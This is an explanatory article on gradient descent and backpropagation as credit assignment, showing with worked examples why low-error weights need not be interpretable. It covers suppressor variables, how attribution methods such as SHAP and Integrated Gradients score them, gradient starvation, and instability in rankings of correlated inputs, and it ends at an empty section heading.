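# Gradient descent as credit assignment, and why low-error weights need not be interpretable features

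## How gradient descent assigns credit for an error

Gradient descent fits a model to data by making many small corrections to its weights, the adjustable numbers in the model's formula. The model turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label for the photograph. A separate formula, the loss, measures the difference between the model's outputs and the right answers as a single number, which is large when the outputs are badly wrong and zero when they are exactly right. The goal of training is to find weights that make the loss small. At each step, gradient descent computes, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. It then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to that rate. Engineers train almost all neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, with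 gradient descent or a close variant.

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights only to reduce the loss, and very different sets of weights can reach the same low loss. A model can therefore predict well even if none of its weights or intermediate values match a concept a person would recognise, such as a tumour, a plural noun or a grandparent. People who rely on a model often want such matches so that they can understand it, and sometimes they exist.

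### The credit-assignment problem

When a model with a million weights gets an answer wrong, the training algorithm must determine which weights to change and by how much. Computer scientists call this the credit-assignment problem, although the science writer Ananthaswamy remarks in *Whose Fault Is it Anyway* that the algorithm really assigns blame.

Minsky (1961) described the credit assignment problem under that name in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, using chess as his example. A chess program finds out whether it won or lost at the end of a game, after making a vast number of decisions. Minsky argued that dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions receives a millionth, works only when the decisions are nearly independent of one another, and that machines of that sort are weak problem solvers. He cited a system built by Friedberg that generated random programs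 of 64 instructions, ran them, and after each success made the individual instructions in the successful program more likely to recur. The system solved some extremely simple problems, but took roughly a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this to rewarding instructions one at a time, when the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that function together.

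Gradient descent avoids part of this difficulty because it has more information than the chess player, who gets only one result per game. Every training example has a right answer, and the loss changes smoothly as the weights change. This makes it possible to calculate a separate share of the credit for each weight, defined as the rate at which the loss would fall if that weight moved and all the others stayed fixed. A weight's share depends on the current values of the other weights, so it can change sign within a few steps.

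### One linear unit

The smallest model that shows the rule at work is a linear unit. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Write $t$ for the target, meaning the right answer for this example. The squared-error loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(t-y)^2$$

where the half is there only to cancel a 2 in the next line. A weight affects the loss by way of the output, so the chain rule splits its effect into two factors. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, take the same route: one factor for how the loss changes with the output, which is $-(t-y)$, and one for how the output changes with the weight, which is just $x_i$. Multiplying them gives the weight gradient,

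$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -(t-y)\,x_i$$

The weight should move against the gradient. With a step size $\eta$ (a small positive number that the person running the training chooses), the update is

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t-y)\,x_i$$

or in words, step size times error times input.

Suppose both weights start at 0, the inputs are 1 and 2, the target is 1 and the step size is 0.1. The output is 0, so the error is 1. One step of gradient descent raises the first weight by 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 and the second by 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2. The output becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5, halfway to the target, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

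Of the 0.5 correction, the input with value 1 contributed 0.1 and the input with value 2 contributed 0.4. The second input is twice as large but contributed four times as much, because an input's size affects how far its weight moves and also multiplies that weight when the model computes its output. Nothing in the example makes the larger input a better clue to the answer.

The shares of the correction also depend on the units of measurement. Suppose the second input is a length, and somebody records it in units ten times smaller, so that 2 becomes 20. The length is the same, but the shares are now 1 to 400, since 20 squared is 400. The old step size is now far too big, as it would move the output from 0 to 40.1. A step of 0.001 moves it to 0.401, of which the first input supplies 0.001. If training continues on this single example until the loss is zero, the original units lead to weights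 of (0.2, 0.4), with the two inputs supplying 0.2 and 0.8 of the answer. In the smaller units, the first input supplies about 0.0025 and the second almost all the rest. Both models are exactly right on the example. In the original units, so are the weights (1, 0), which ignore the second input, and (3, −1), with which the second input lowers the output.

One example cannot determine two weights. With enough varied examples, a linear unit has a single best setting of its weights, and the choice of measurement units for the inputs affects only how fast training reaches it. When inputs are redundant, however, even a very large dataset does not determine a single best setting.

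Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, built a version of this rule into Adaline, a machine about the size of a lunch pail with sixteen toggle switches in a four-by-four grid. Each switch sent +1 or −1. The machine had seventeen weights, one per switch and one for a constant input, which the operator set by hand on adjustable resistors. To train it, the operator set a pattern on the switches, read the error off a meter, and changed all seventeen weights by the same amount, each in the direction that reduced the error. Each change removed one seventeenth of the original error, so the error on that pattern fell to zero. In one trial, they had the machine sort six patterns, shapes of the letters T, G and F, by moving the needle to +60, 0 or −60.

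In the notation above, Adaline has a step size of 1/17 and inputs that are always +1 or −1. Each input can therefore affect the direction its weight moves but not the distance, so the imbalance between 1:4 and 1:400 could not arise. It does arise with ordinary measurements, whose magnitudes vary.

### Passing the error back through hidden units

A linear unit can only add up evidence one input at a time, so it cannot do some tasks. The classic example has two on/off inputs and requires a 1 when exactly one of them is on. Neither input alone gives any hint of the answer. The chapter by Rumelhart and colleagues shows that adding one unit is enough. This unit comes on only when both inputs are on, and its connection of weight −2 then cancels their combined effect on the output. A unit like this, between the inputs and the output, is a hidden unit, and many people call it a neuron.

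Hidden units bring the credit-assignment problem back, because nobody supplies a target for them. The data say what the output should have been, and are silent about what the unit in the middle should have been doing. Backpropagation is a way to compute the missing error. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, which squeezes it to a number $o$ between 0 and 1. For an output unit $k$ the error signal is the familiar difference times the slope of the curve,

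$$\delta_k = (t_k - o_k)\,o_k(1-o_k)$$

and for a hidden unit $j$ it is

$$\delta_j = o_j(1-o_j)\sum_k \delta_k\,w_{kj}$$

A weight into unit $j$ from unit $i$ then changes by $\eta\,\delta_j\,o_i$, which is again step size times error times input.

The hidden unit's formula has three parts. Inside the sum, $\delta_k$ is the error signal of a unit further up, which is how fast the loss would fall if that unit's total input rose. The weight $w_{kj}$ is the strength of the connection from the hidden unit to that unit, so the error signal passed back is proportional to the hidden unit's influence. If the hidden unit feeds several units, their contributions add up and can cancel. Finally, $o_j(1-o_j)$ is the slope of the curve at the hidden unit's current output. It is largest, at 0.25, when the output is 0.5, and falls towards zero as the output nears 0 or 1. The weights into units in the middle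 of their range therefore change most. Rumelhart and colleagues describe these units as not yet committed to being on or off, and suspect that this helps to keep learning stable.

Suppose a hidden unit has output 0.5 and feeds two output units through weights of 2 and −1, and the output units' error signals are 0.10 and 0.04. The weighted sum of these signals is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. Multiplying it by the slope of the hidden unit's activation function, 0.25, gives the hidden unit an error signal of 0.04. With a step size of 0.1, a weight bringing the unit an input of 1 would rise by 0.004. If the unit's output had been 0.99, the slope would have been about 0.01 and the correction about 25 times smaller for the same output error signals.

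The calculation runs from the top layer down, with each layer using the error signals of the layer above. A backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass that produced the output. Changing each weight slightly in turn and rerunning the model would take a million forward passes for a million weights. This efficiency is a large part of why the method spread.

Every quantity in the three formulas is an output, a target, a slope or a weight, so no term rewards a hidden unit for keeping to one job or being easy to describe. Which unit ends up with which job depends partly on chance. Two hidden units with identical connections and starting weights would always receive identical corrections, so training starts from small random weights, which give the units different initial tendencies. The error surface is a simple bowl for a linear unit, but with hidden units it can have several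 low places. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) found that their networks very rarely got stuck at solutions much worse than the best one, and that a few extra connections usually provided a path around the obstacle. Many different sets of weights can therefore give low error, so training may not produce the particular, recognisable solution someone hopes to find inside the network.

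### How much credit each step really earns

A weight's gradient predicts how the loss will change if the weight moves by a tiny amount. Training takes larger steps, and usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples to save time. In *LCA* (Loss Change Allocation), a 2019 study from Uber's AI laboratory, Lan, Liu and colleagues measured how each weight's actual movement affected the loss. For each weight at each step, they multiplied the distance the weight moved by the gradient of the loss over the whole training set. A negative product means that the weight helped to lower the loss on that step, and a positive one means that it helped to raise it. The products for all the weights add up to approximately the change in the loss. To tighten the approximation, they also took the gradient at the middle and end of each step, and cut steps into smaller pieces until the sum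 came within 0.001 of the true change at each iteration and within 1% over the whole run.

Lan and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and two on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Among the weights that had any effect on the loss, the share that helped reduce it on an average step ranged from 50.2% to 57.8%, depending on the network and the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into steps). For the CIFAR-10 networks, the share was always 50% or 51%. Individual weights also helped on about half of the steps and hurt on the rest, and in one CIFAR-10 network they reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. Lan and colleagues list the likely causes as a batch whose gradient points the wrong way, momentum left over from earlier steps, or a step too long for a sharply curved part of the loss surface. In the same CIFAR-10 network, the last layer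 had the net effect of increasing the loss over the whole of training. Freezing that layer at its random starting values led to a lower final loss, although the other layers then helped less.

In the simplest digit network, about a fifth of the weights had no effect on a typical step, mostly because they come from pixels at the edge of the image that are dark in every picture. This fits the linear rule, which multiplies the step size by the error and the input, so a weight with zero input does not change. The weights from these pixels keep their random starting values throughout training, so their values in the finished network mean nothing.

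These networks are small, and the method needs the gradient over the entire training set at every step, so the exact percentages may not carry over to large models. Still, a weight's final value is the result of thousands of updates that partly cancel, so it is not a steadily growing measure of how much the weight has helped reduce the error.

### Features, and a network that people could read

An input is a raw number that goes into a model. A feature is a quantity that the model computes from its inputs and uses, such as the output of a hidden unit. (Many papers also call the inputs features, which blurs the difference between the data people supplied and what the model learned to compute from it.) A feature is interpretable if a person can correctly describe its behaviour using a concept they already have or could learn. Gradient descent always produces features of some kind in a network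 with hidden units, but this doesn't guarantee that they are interpretable. Early evidence that they are was encouraging.

The best-known case is the family-tree network in the *Nature* paper by Rumelhart and colleagues. The network learned facts about two families of twelve people, one English and one Italian, whose trees had the same shape. Each fact was a triple such as Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer, and the network had to produce the third item from the first two. Each person and each of the twelve relationships had its own input unit, so the input did not encode anyone's age or nationality. The 24 person units fed only six hidden units, and the relationship units fed another six. Two more hidden layers, of twelve and six units, led to 24 output units, one per person. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of 104 cases for 1,500 sweeps.

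They then looked at the weights into the six units for people. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. A second encoded a person's generation, which was not given in the input, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the remaining units ignored nationality, so the later layers received similar inputs for an English person and their Italian counterpart, and what the network learned about one family could apply to the other. The network correctly answered the four cases that were not in its training data.

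In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, a longer treatment of the same task, Hinton (1986) prefers to describe such units by listing the people for whom each is active. Calling a unit the "old" unit raises awkward questions about whether the network understands what old means. On this description, each unit divides the people into two groups, and a good set of units is one whose divisions make the regularities of the family easy to express.

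His description also shows that the result depended on luck, or at least on favourable conditions. There are more than eight million ways to divide 24 people into two groups, and because each person has a separate input unit, a single hidden unit can learn any of them. Only a handful have names in English. The network arrived at divisions with names because generation and branch help to predict who is whose aunt, and the researchers had built a data set with few other regularities. They also shrank each weight by 0.2% after every update, a practice known as weight decay, which they say makes the weights easier to interpret. A weight that doesn't help to reduce the loss fades away, and the remaining weights are easier to examine. Having only six units for 24 people would also favour divisions that help to predict many facts at once.

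The good score on unseen cases is less reliable than it looks. In *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, Paccanaro and Hinton later reported that networks of this type typically made one or two errors even when only four cases were held out. They count 112 triples where the *Nature* paper has 104, probably because eight of the questions, such as who Colin's aunts are, have two right answers. They agree that the 1986 network made the meaningful features of the people and relations explicit. So even here, readable units did not guarantee fully reliable answers on new cases.

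The example still shaped expectations. According to the abstract of the *Nature* paper, hidden units in general "come to represent important features of the task domain", and Hinton, in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, calls developing learning procedures with that result a major goal of the field. One small network trained on a task made of concepts cannot establish that training a network is much the same as discovering the concepts behind a task, though a reader could easily come away believing it.

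### Two gradients and three questions

So far "gradient" has meant the weight gradient: how fast the loss changes when a weight changes. Many methods for explaining a trained model use a different quantity, the input gradient, which is how fast the output changes when an input changes and the weights stay fixed. Backpropagation can compute either, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. The linear unit from earlier, with inputs (1, 2) and target 1, keeps them apart:

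| Stage | Weights | Output | Loss | Weight gradient | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) |
| After one step | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.125 | (−0.5, −1) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| After many steps | (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) |

A linear unit's weight gradient is large at the start of training, when the unit ignores its inputs, and vanishes once the answer is right. It drives training but gives no information about a model that already fits its data. The input gradient, which for a linear unit is just the weights, describes the finished model. It is therefore used in attributions, which are scores meant to measure how much each input mattered to one output. Neither gradient measures whether it is sensible to rely on an input.

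"How much did this input matter?" is itself a loose way to ask, because it can mean any of these:

- Does the input carry information about the label (the right answer)? This is a question about the data, and one can settle it before any model exists.
- Does the output respond to the input? This is about the model, and the input gradient answers it for small changes around one particular case.
- Would the decision change without the input? This is about the model and one case together, and it also depends on what "without" means, since something has to go in the input's place: a zero, an average, a value from another example.

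The trained unit in the table's last row shows that an output can respond to an input without that input determining the decision. Suppose somebody uses the unit to say yes whenever its output is above 0.5. For the inputs (1, 2) the output is 1. The output responds to the first input at a rate of 0.2, but setting that input to zero lowers the output only to 0.8, which is still a yes. Setting the second input to zero instead lowers the output to 0.2, which changes the answer to no. Where a unit's curve has gone flat, the input gradient can also be close to zero even though removing the input would change the decision. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, is designed to correct this by adding up gradients along a path.

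In another network from the *Nature* paper, an input can affect the right answer without carrying any information about it by itself. The network has six on/off inputs in a row and must detect whether the pattern is symmetrical about the middle, as 8 of the 64 possible patterns are. Whether a given input is on or off, 4 of the 32 possible patterns are symmetrical, so knowing that input alone doesn't help predict the label. Yet flipping any single input in a symmetrical pattern makes it asymmetrical and changes the right answer. In the half of all patterns that have two or three mismatched pairs, no single flip changes the answer.

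After 1,425 sweeps of training, Rumelhart and colleagues found that this network had learned a solution using two hidden units. Each unit gives mirror-image inputs weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical pattern sums to zero and leaves both units off. The three weight sizes are in the ratio 1:2:4, so every possible left half produces a different total, which only its mirror image can cancel. Any asymmetrical pattern switches on one of the two units, which shuts off the output. A person can fully understand this solution, though few would have had a name for the feature beforehand. But someone who tested each of the six inputs separately for a link with the label would have found none, and might have dropped them all.

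A model can also make no use of an input that predicts the label. When two inputs carry the same information, some weights with the lowest possible loss use only one of them. The input gradient for the unused input is then zero, and removing that input wouldn't change the model's decisions, even though it predicts the label in the data exactly as well as the other one.

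## A two-input classifier whose weights mislead

A model can leave out an input that predicts the label, and it can also depend heavily on an input that does not predict the label at all. Both happen in classifiers with only two inputs, where a reader can check every number by hand.

### A large weight on an uninformative input

Suppose that a label $y$ is either +1 or −1. One sensor records the label plus some noise $n$, and a second sensor records the same noise and nothing else:

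$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The weights (1, −1) recover the label exactly, since $x_1 - x_2 = y$. If the noise is 3, a positive case has the inputs (4, 3) and a negative case has (2, 3), so the differences are 1 and −1. The second input is 3 in both cases. A classifier that had only $x_2$ would do no better than chance, yet in the perfect classifier its weight has the same magnitude as that of $x_1$.

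Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor, because it helps by cancelling noise in another input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of two measurement channels in a brain recording. One channel picks up the brain signal of interest mixed with the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. Someone who read the weights as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that both channels contain it. From two non-zero weights, one can conclude only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

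Under the rule for a linear unit (step size times error times input), $x_2$ gets a weight only because it can cancel noise that the weight on $x_1$ lets into the output. Suppose both weights start at 0, the noise has mean 0 and variance 1, and each update is averaged over many cases. At first the output is 0, so the error is $y$. The average of $y$ times $x_1$ is 1, and the average of $y$ times $x_2$ is 0, because the noise is unrelated to the label. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives the weights (0.1, 0). The output now contains a tenth of the noise, and the error is $0.9y - 0.1n$. The average of this error times $x_2$ is −0.1, so the second weight falls. After two steps the weights are (0.18, −0.01), and they continue towards (1, −1).

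The second input does become informative once the first is known. If $x_1$ is 3, the noise must be 2 in a positive case and 4 in a negative case, so $x_2$ determines the label. *cc-Shapley* (2026) defines suppressors by this effect. In causal analysis, $x_1$ is a collider, a variable that two others influence. Looking only at cases where a collider has a given value creates an association between its causes.

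### The best weights when the noise only partly matches

Two real sensors seldom record identical noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) therefore studied a version in which each sensor has its own normally distributed noise and the two noises are correlated, in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (XAI stands for explainable AI). Here the noise has variance 0.8 in $x_1$ and 0.5 in $x_2$, with a correlation of 0.5, so the covariance is 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.316.

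The best classifier subtracts from $x_1$ whatever multiple $k$ of $x_2$ leaves the least noise. The variance of the remaining noise is

$$0.8 - 2k(0.316) + 0.5k^2$$

which is smallest at $k$ = 0.316/0.5 = 0.632, where it equals 0.6. This gives the weights (1, −0.632). Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no decision, so Wilming and colleagues scale the pair to length 1 by dividing by √(1 + 0.632²) = 1.183. The result is (0.85, −0.53).

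For a positive case, the output before scaling is 1 plus normal noise with a standard deviation of √0.6 = 0.775, and the classifier is right whenever the output is above 0. A mistake requires the output to fall at least 1/0.775 = 1.29 standard deviations below its mean, so the classifier is right 90.2% of the time. Negative cases mirror positive ones, so this is also the overall accuracy. With $x_1$ alone, the standard deviation is √0.8 = 0.894, the distance is 1.12 standard deviations, and the accuracy is 86.8%. Adding $x_2$ removes about a quarter of the mistakes, although $x_2$ is only 50% accurate by itself.

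No classifier of any kind can do better on these data, so the weight on $x_2$ is not the result of poor training. That weight can even exceed the weight on $x_1$, and it is more than twice as large when the noise variances are 1 and 0.15 and the correlation is −0.8. In that case, by the same calculation as before, using $x_2$ raises accuracy from 84.1% to 95.2%.

### Converting weights into patterns

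Haufe and colleagues distinguish two uses for a model of brain data. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs to extract a mental state from the recordings as accurately as possible, and the weights describe how to do that. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the brain activity shows up in the recordings, which the weights may not show. A surgeon who relied on them could cut through the wrong region.

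Their repair turns the first description into the second. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs and, when there is one output, divides by the output's variance:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top x)}$$

They call the result an activation pattern. Each entry of $\Sigma_x w$ is the covariance between one input and the model's output. In the Gaussian example the variance of $x_1$ is 1.8, of which the label supplies 1 and the noise 0.8. With the weights (1, −0.632), the entries are:

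- for $x_1$: 1.8 × 1 − 0.316 × 0.632 = 1.6
- for $x_2$: 0.316 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.632 = 0

The output's variance is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so the pattern is (1, 0). This matches the example's data, in which the label enters $x_1$ with strength 1 and does not enter $x_2$.

The zero results from complete training. The weight gradient for $x_2$ under squared error is minus the average of the error times $x_2$, and training stops when that average reaches zero. Since the label is uncorrelated with $x_2$, the output must then be uncorrelated with it too. For a linear unit trained to the end, each entry of $\Sigma_x w$ is therefore the covariance between that input and the label, which can be computed without a model. If training is incomplete, the conversion can give a nonzero score to an input that the model does not use. For example, a model with the weights (1, 0) does not use $x_2$, but its pattern gives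 $x_2$ a score of 0.316/1.8 = 0.18 because $x_2$ shares noise with $x_1$.

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests another proposal, which is to transform the inputs so that they are no longer correlated. One way to do this here is to replace $x_1$ with $x_1 - 0.632x_2$, after which the best classifier gives $x_2$ a weight of zero. But neither sensor recorded the new first input, and computing it still requires the suppressor.

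### Which explanation methods fail the test

Wilming and colleagues used the Gaussian classifier as an exam for explanation methods. Their criterion is that an input can be important only if it has some statistical association with the label, so a method passes if it gives $x_2$ a score of zero. They derived a formula for each method's score. The table works out several scores for noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, using the weights (0.85, −0.53). (Dividing the weights by 1.183 multiplies the activation pattern by the same number, so its entry for $x_1$ is now 1.18 instead of 1.)

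| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.85 | −0.53 |
| SHAP, for a case with inputs (1, 1) | 0.85 | −0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients, same case, starting from (0, 0) | 0.85 | −0.53 |
| Increase in squared error when the weight becomes 0 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Increase in squared error after shuffling the input's values | 1.98 | 0.29 |
| Haufe's activation pattern | 1.18 | 0 |

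SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs by averaging what each input adds to every possible subset of the others. In its usual form it treats the inputs as independent, and for a linear model the score is then the weight times the input's distance from its average. Integrated Gradients uses the distance from a chosen starting point instead. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for Integrated Gradients squares the inputs, which is a slip, but the correct score is also non-zero.)

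LIME also fails because it explains a decision by fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs at points around that case, which recovers roughly the same weights when the classifier is linear. Partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one input varies, also slope for $x_2$. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the nearest case with a different decision, change $x_2$ too. From the inputs (1, 0), the nearest point on the decision boundary is about (0.29, 0.45), so both inputs have to change.

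Besides the activation pattern, a few methods pass. One plots the average output among real cases that share a value of the input, and another, FIRM, measures how much those averages vary. A version of SHAP based on the share of variance explained also passes if it uses a single fitted model. Wilming and colleagues attribute these successes to the methods' use of correlations in the training data. That can't be the full explanation, because a variant of SHAP that accounts for the correlations still credits $x_2$, with a score that also depends on the value of $x_1$.

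### Suppressors in non-linear models

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, extended the activation pattern to neural networks. In the (1, −1) example, they rotated the direction of the noise while keeping the signal fixed. The best weights rotated with the noise, because they mainly serve to cancel it. The researchers then estimated patterns from data for every neuron in a network, with separate patterns for positive and negative total inputs because many neurons output zero when the total is negative. Their PatternNet method runs the backward pass with these patterns in place of the weights, and their PatternAttribution method uses each weight multiplied by its pattern.

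They tested both on VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. In the higher layers, a neuron's weights described the signal it detects hardly better than a random direction did. In a second test, they blanked out patches of a photograph in order of their attribution. The network's confidence fell fastest with PatternAttribution's ordering, and the simpler version with one pattern per neuron performed poorly.

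Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, note that PatternNet and PatternAttribution have since shown weaknesses on non-linear tests with suppressors. Their own method, PatternLocal, works on one case at a time. It first fits a linear model around the case, as LIME does. It then applies Haufe's conversion to training examples near the case, dividing each input's covariance with the linear model's output by that output's variance.

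They illustrate it with two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a noise term $d$. The inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label is positive when the two signals have the same sign. The ideal score is

$$(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$$

whose input gradients are $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_1 - s_2$. For a case with $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$ these are 1, 2 and 1, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets as much credit as $x_1$. In the conversion, the covariance for $x_3$ is the variance of $d$ times (1 − 2 + 1), which is zero.

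The derivation assumes that the covariances of the whole data set also hold among the examples near the case. This is approximately true if the neighbourhood is wide. In a very narrow one, the examples spread about equally in every direction, the correlation between the noises disappears, and the result is again the input gradient. The user therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to contain the correlated noise but narrow enough for a linear model to fit.

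On two sets of synthetic images with known informative pixels, PatternLocal generally marked the right region better than ten alternatives. The exception was a set with correlated noise and shapes that moved and rotated, where simple edge detectors did as well or better without using the classifier. PatternLocal also needs training data that resemble the input being explained and line up with it, so it suits brain scans but not casual photographs.

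The three-input example also shows a gap in the criterion from the 2023 exam. The label depends on whether two independent signals agree, so neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone carries any information about it. If the criterion were applied to one input at a time, all three inputs would count as unimportant. But $x_1$ and $x_2$ predict the label as a pair, while the suppressor $x_3$ paired with either of them does not predict it.

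### Two identical inputs

The opposite problem, information without weight, needs only two copies of the same input. Let $x_1 = x_2 = x$ and let the target be $x$ itself, so each input predicts the target perfectly. The output is $(w_1 + w_2)x$, and the loss is zero whenever the weights add up to 1. The error and the input are the same for both weights, so every update changes both by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. Where training ends therefore depends on where it starts:

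| Starting weights | Final weights | Output if the second input fails and reads 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (½, ½) | half the target |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | exactly the target |
| (0.9, −0.3) | (1.1, −0.1) | 1.1 times the target |

In the third row, the starting weights add up to 0.6, so each weight rises by 0.2. One input ends up with a negative weight even though it matches the target perfectly. All three models have zero loss, and their predictions differ only when the two inputs differ, which never happens in the training data.

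Weight decay removes the dependence on the starting point, because among all pairs that add up to 1, (½, ½) has the smallest sum of squares. In effect, the person training the model has added a rule for sharing credit that the data don't supply. Haufe's conversion gives the pattern (1, 1) for all three models, since the output equals $x$ in each. This pattern correctly shows that both inputs carry the signal, but it doesn't show that the second model ignores one of them.

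### Blocking in animals

Psychologists had seen something like the second row of the table in animals. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats to fear a noise by following it with a shock, then presented the noise and a light together before the same shock. Afterwards the rats showed little fear of the light alone, although it had reliably preceded a shock. Rats that had only been exposed to the noise and light together did fear the light. Kamin called the effect blocking, because learning about the noise first blocked learning about the light.

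Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that accounts for this. On each trial, the strength $V_i$ of each cue that is present changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \eta\,(\lambda - V_{\text{total}})$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength that the shock can support, $V_{\text{total}}$ is the sum over all the cues present, and $\eta$ is a learning rate that in the full rule can differ between cues. With cues coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, this is step size times error times input, the same rule as for the linear unit. A rat that has already learned about the noise starts the second stage at (1, 0). The shock is fully expected, the error is zero, and the light gains nothing. A rat without that history starts at (0, 0) and ends at (½, ½).

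Only the arithmetic matches. Psychologists have also explained blocking by supposing that animals stop paying attention to a redundant cue, a different mechanism that gives the same result in this experiment.

### Gradient starvation

One strong feature can block a weaker one within a single training run of a network. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. To demonstrate it, the researchers brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture in a training set, so that brightness alone separated the classes. They tested the trained network on unaltered pictures and reported that the brightness feature had starved all the others.

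The cause is the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use. For a label $y$ of ±1 and a logit $f$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-yf})$, and the error signal passed back to the weights has size $1/(1 + e^{yf})$. The signal is 0.5 when the logit is 0. Once a strong feature has pushed the logit to 5 on the correct side, the signal is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. That example then changes any weight that could learn a second feature about 75 times more slowly.

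The strength of one input also affects how much credit another receives. When the change of measurement units in the previous section made the second input's numbers ten times larger, the first input's share of the answer fell from 0.2 to about 0.0025, although the first input had not changed.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a result of this kind for networks with the cross-entropy loss. They say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. They show that this happens whenever the two features have different strengths and the training examples mix them. The proof covers two features and two classes in extremely wide networks, whose outputs are almost linear functions of their weights, and it assumes the mixing is slight.

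They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on points that form two interlocking curves. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Its boundary ran so close to the points that a small disturbance could change the decision. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not help. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits helped, because the penalty prevents the strong feature from making the network extremely confident.

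Starvation can help when the dominant feature also predicts the label in new data, because leaving out weaker features can keep the network from fitting chance patterns in the training set, as Pezeshki and colleagues point out. But the training loss cannot show whether a weak feature is a chance pattern or the one people care about.

### Can any ranking of correlated inputs be trusted?

If equally good models split the credit differently, a ranking of inputs by importance may not survive retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, turn this into a theorem. They ask for three properties:

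- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one input above another whenever that input has the larger attribution in the model. (This is narrower than the usual sense of faithful, which concerns what happens when an input changes.)
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

The theorem rests on one assumption, called the Rashomon property, that for any two inputs in a correlated group, some model gives the first a larger attribution and some other model gives the second a larger one. A complete ranking must place one of the two inputs above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. In one of those models the lower-ranked input has the larger attribution, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

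The identical inputs illustrate the theorem. Starting weights of (0.9, −0.3) lead to (1.1, −0.1), and starting weights of (−0.3, 0.9) lead to (−0.1, 1.1). By weight size, the first input ranks first in one model and the second ranks first in the other, so any fixed ranking is wrong for one of the models.

The argument is valid, but it needs a stronger assumption than correlated inputs, the condition named in the preprint's subtitle, "Under Collinearity". If training always starts from (0, 0) or uses weight decay, every run on the identical inputs ends in a tie, and the two opposing models never appear. The Gaussian classifier is a clearer counterexample. Its inputs have a correlation of 0.33, but there is only one best direction for the weights, and $x_1$ has the larger weight in it. With enough data, every run would rank $x_1$ first, and that ranking is faithful, stable and complete. The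 assumption holds when inputs are nearly interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues offer a proof that the Rashomon property is inevitable for any positive correlation, but the step in which each order occurs half the time requires the data, as well as the training algorithm, to be symmetric in the two inputs.

They checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not how often real data satisfy the assumption. Their survey found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public data sets, which suggests the problem is common. Their estimates of the size of the effect are rougher. For gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, their idealised formula predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the favoured input gets 5.3 times the credit of its partner, but in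 their own runs the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

Their solution is to give up completeness. They retrain the model at least 25 times, average the attributions and report a tie when two inputs are interchangeable, which they say brings the rate of reversals below 1%. Averaging the models (1, 0) and (0, 1) in this way gives each input a half. That describes the training procedure well, but it is the wrong answer for someone whose loan application the model (1, 0) rejected, because the second input played no part in that decision. Caraker and colleagues accept the distinction: faithfulness concerns one model, and stability concerns everything the procedure might have produced. (Other theorems limit what Integrated Gradients and SHAP can reveal even about one fixed model.)

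### Is it an error to credit a suppressor?

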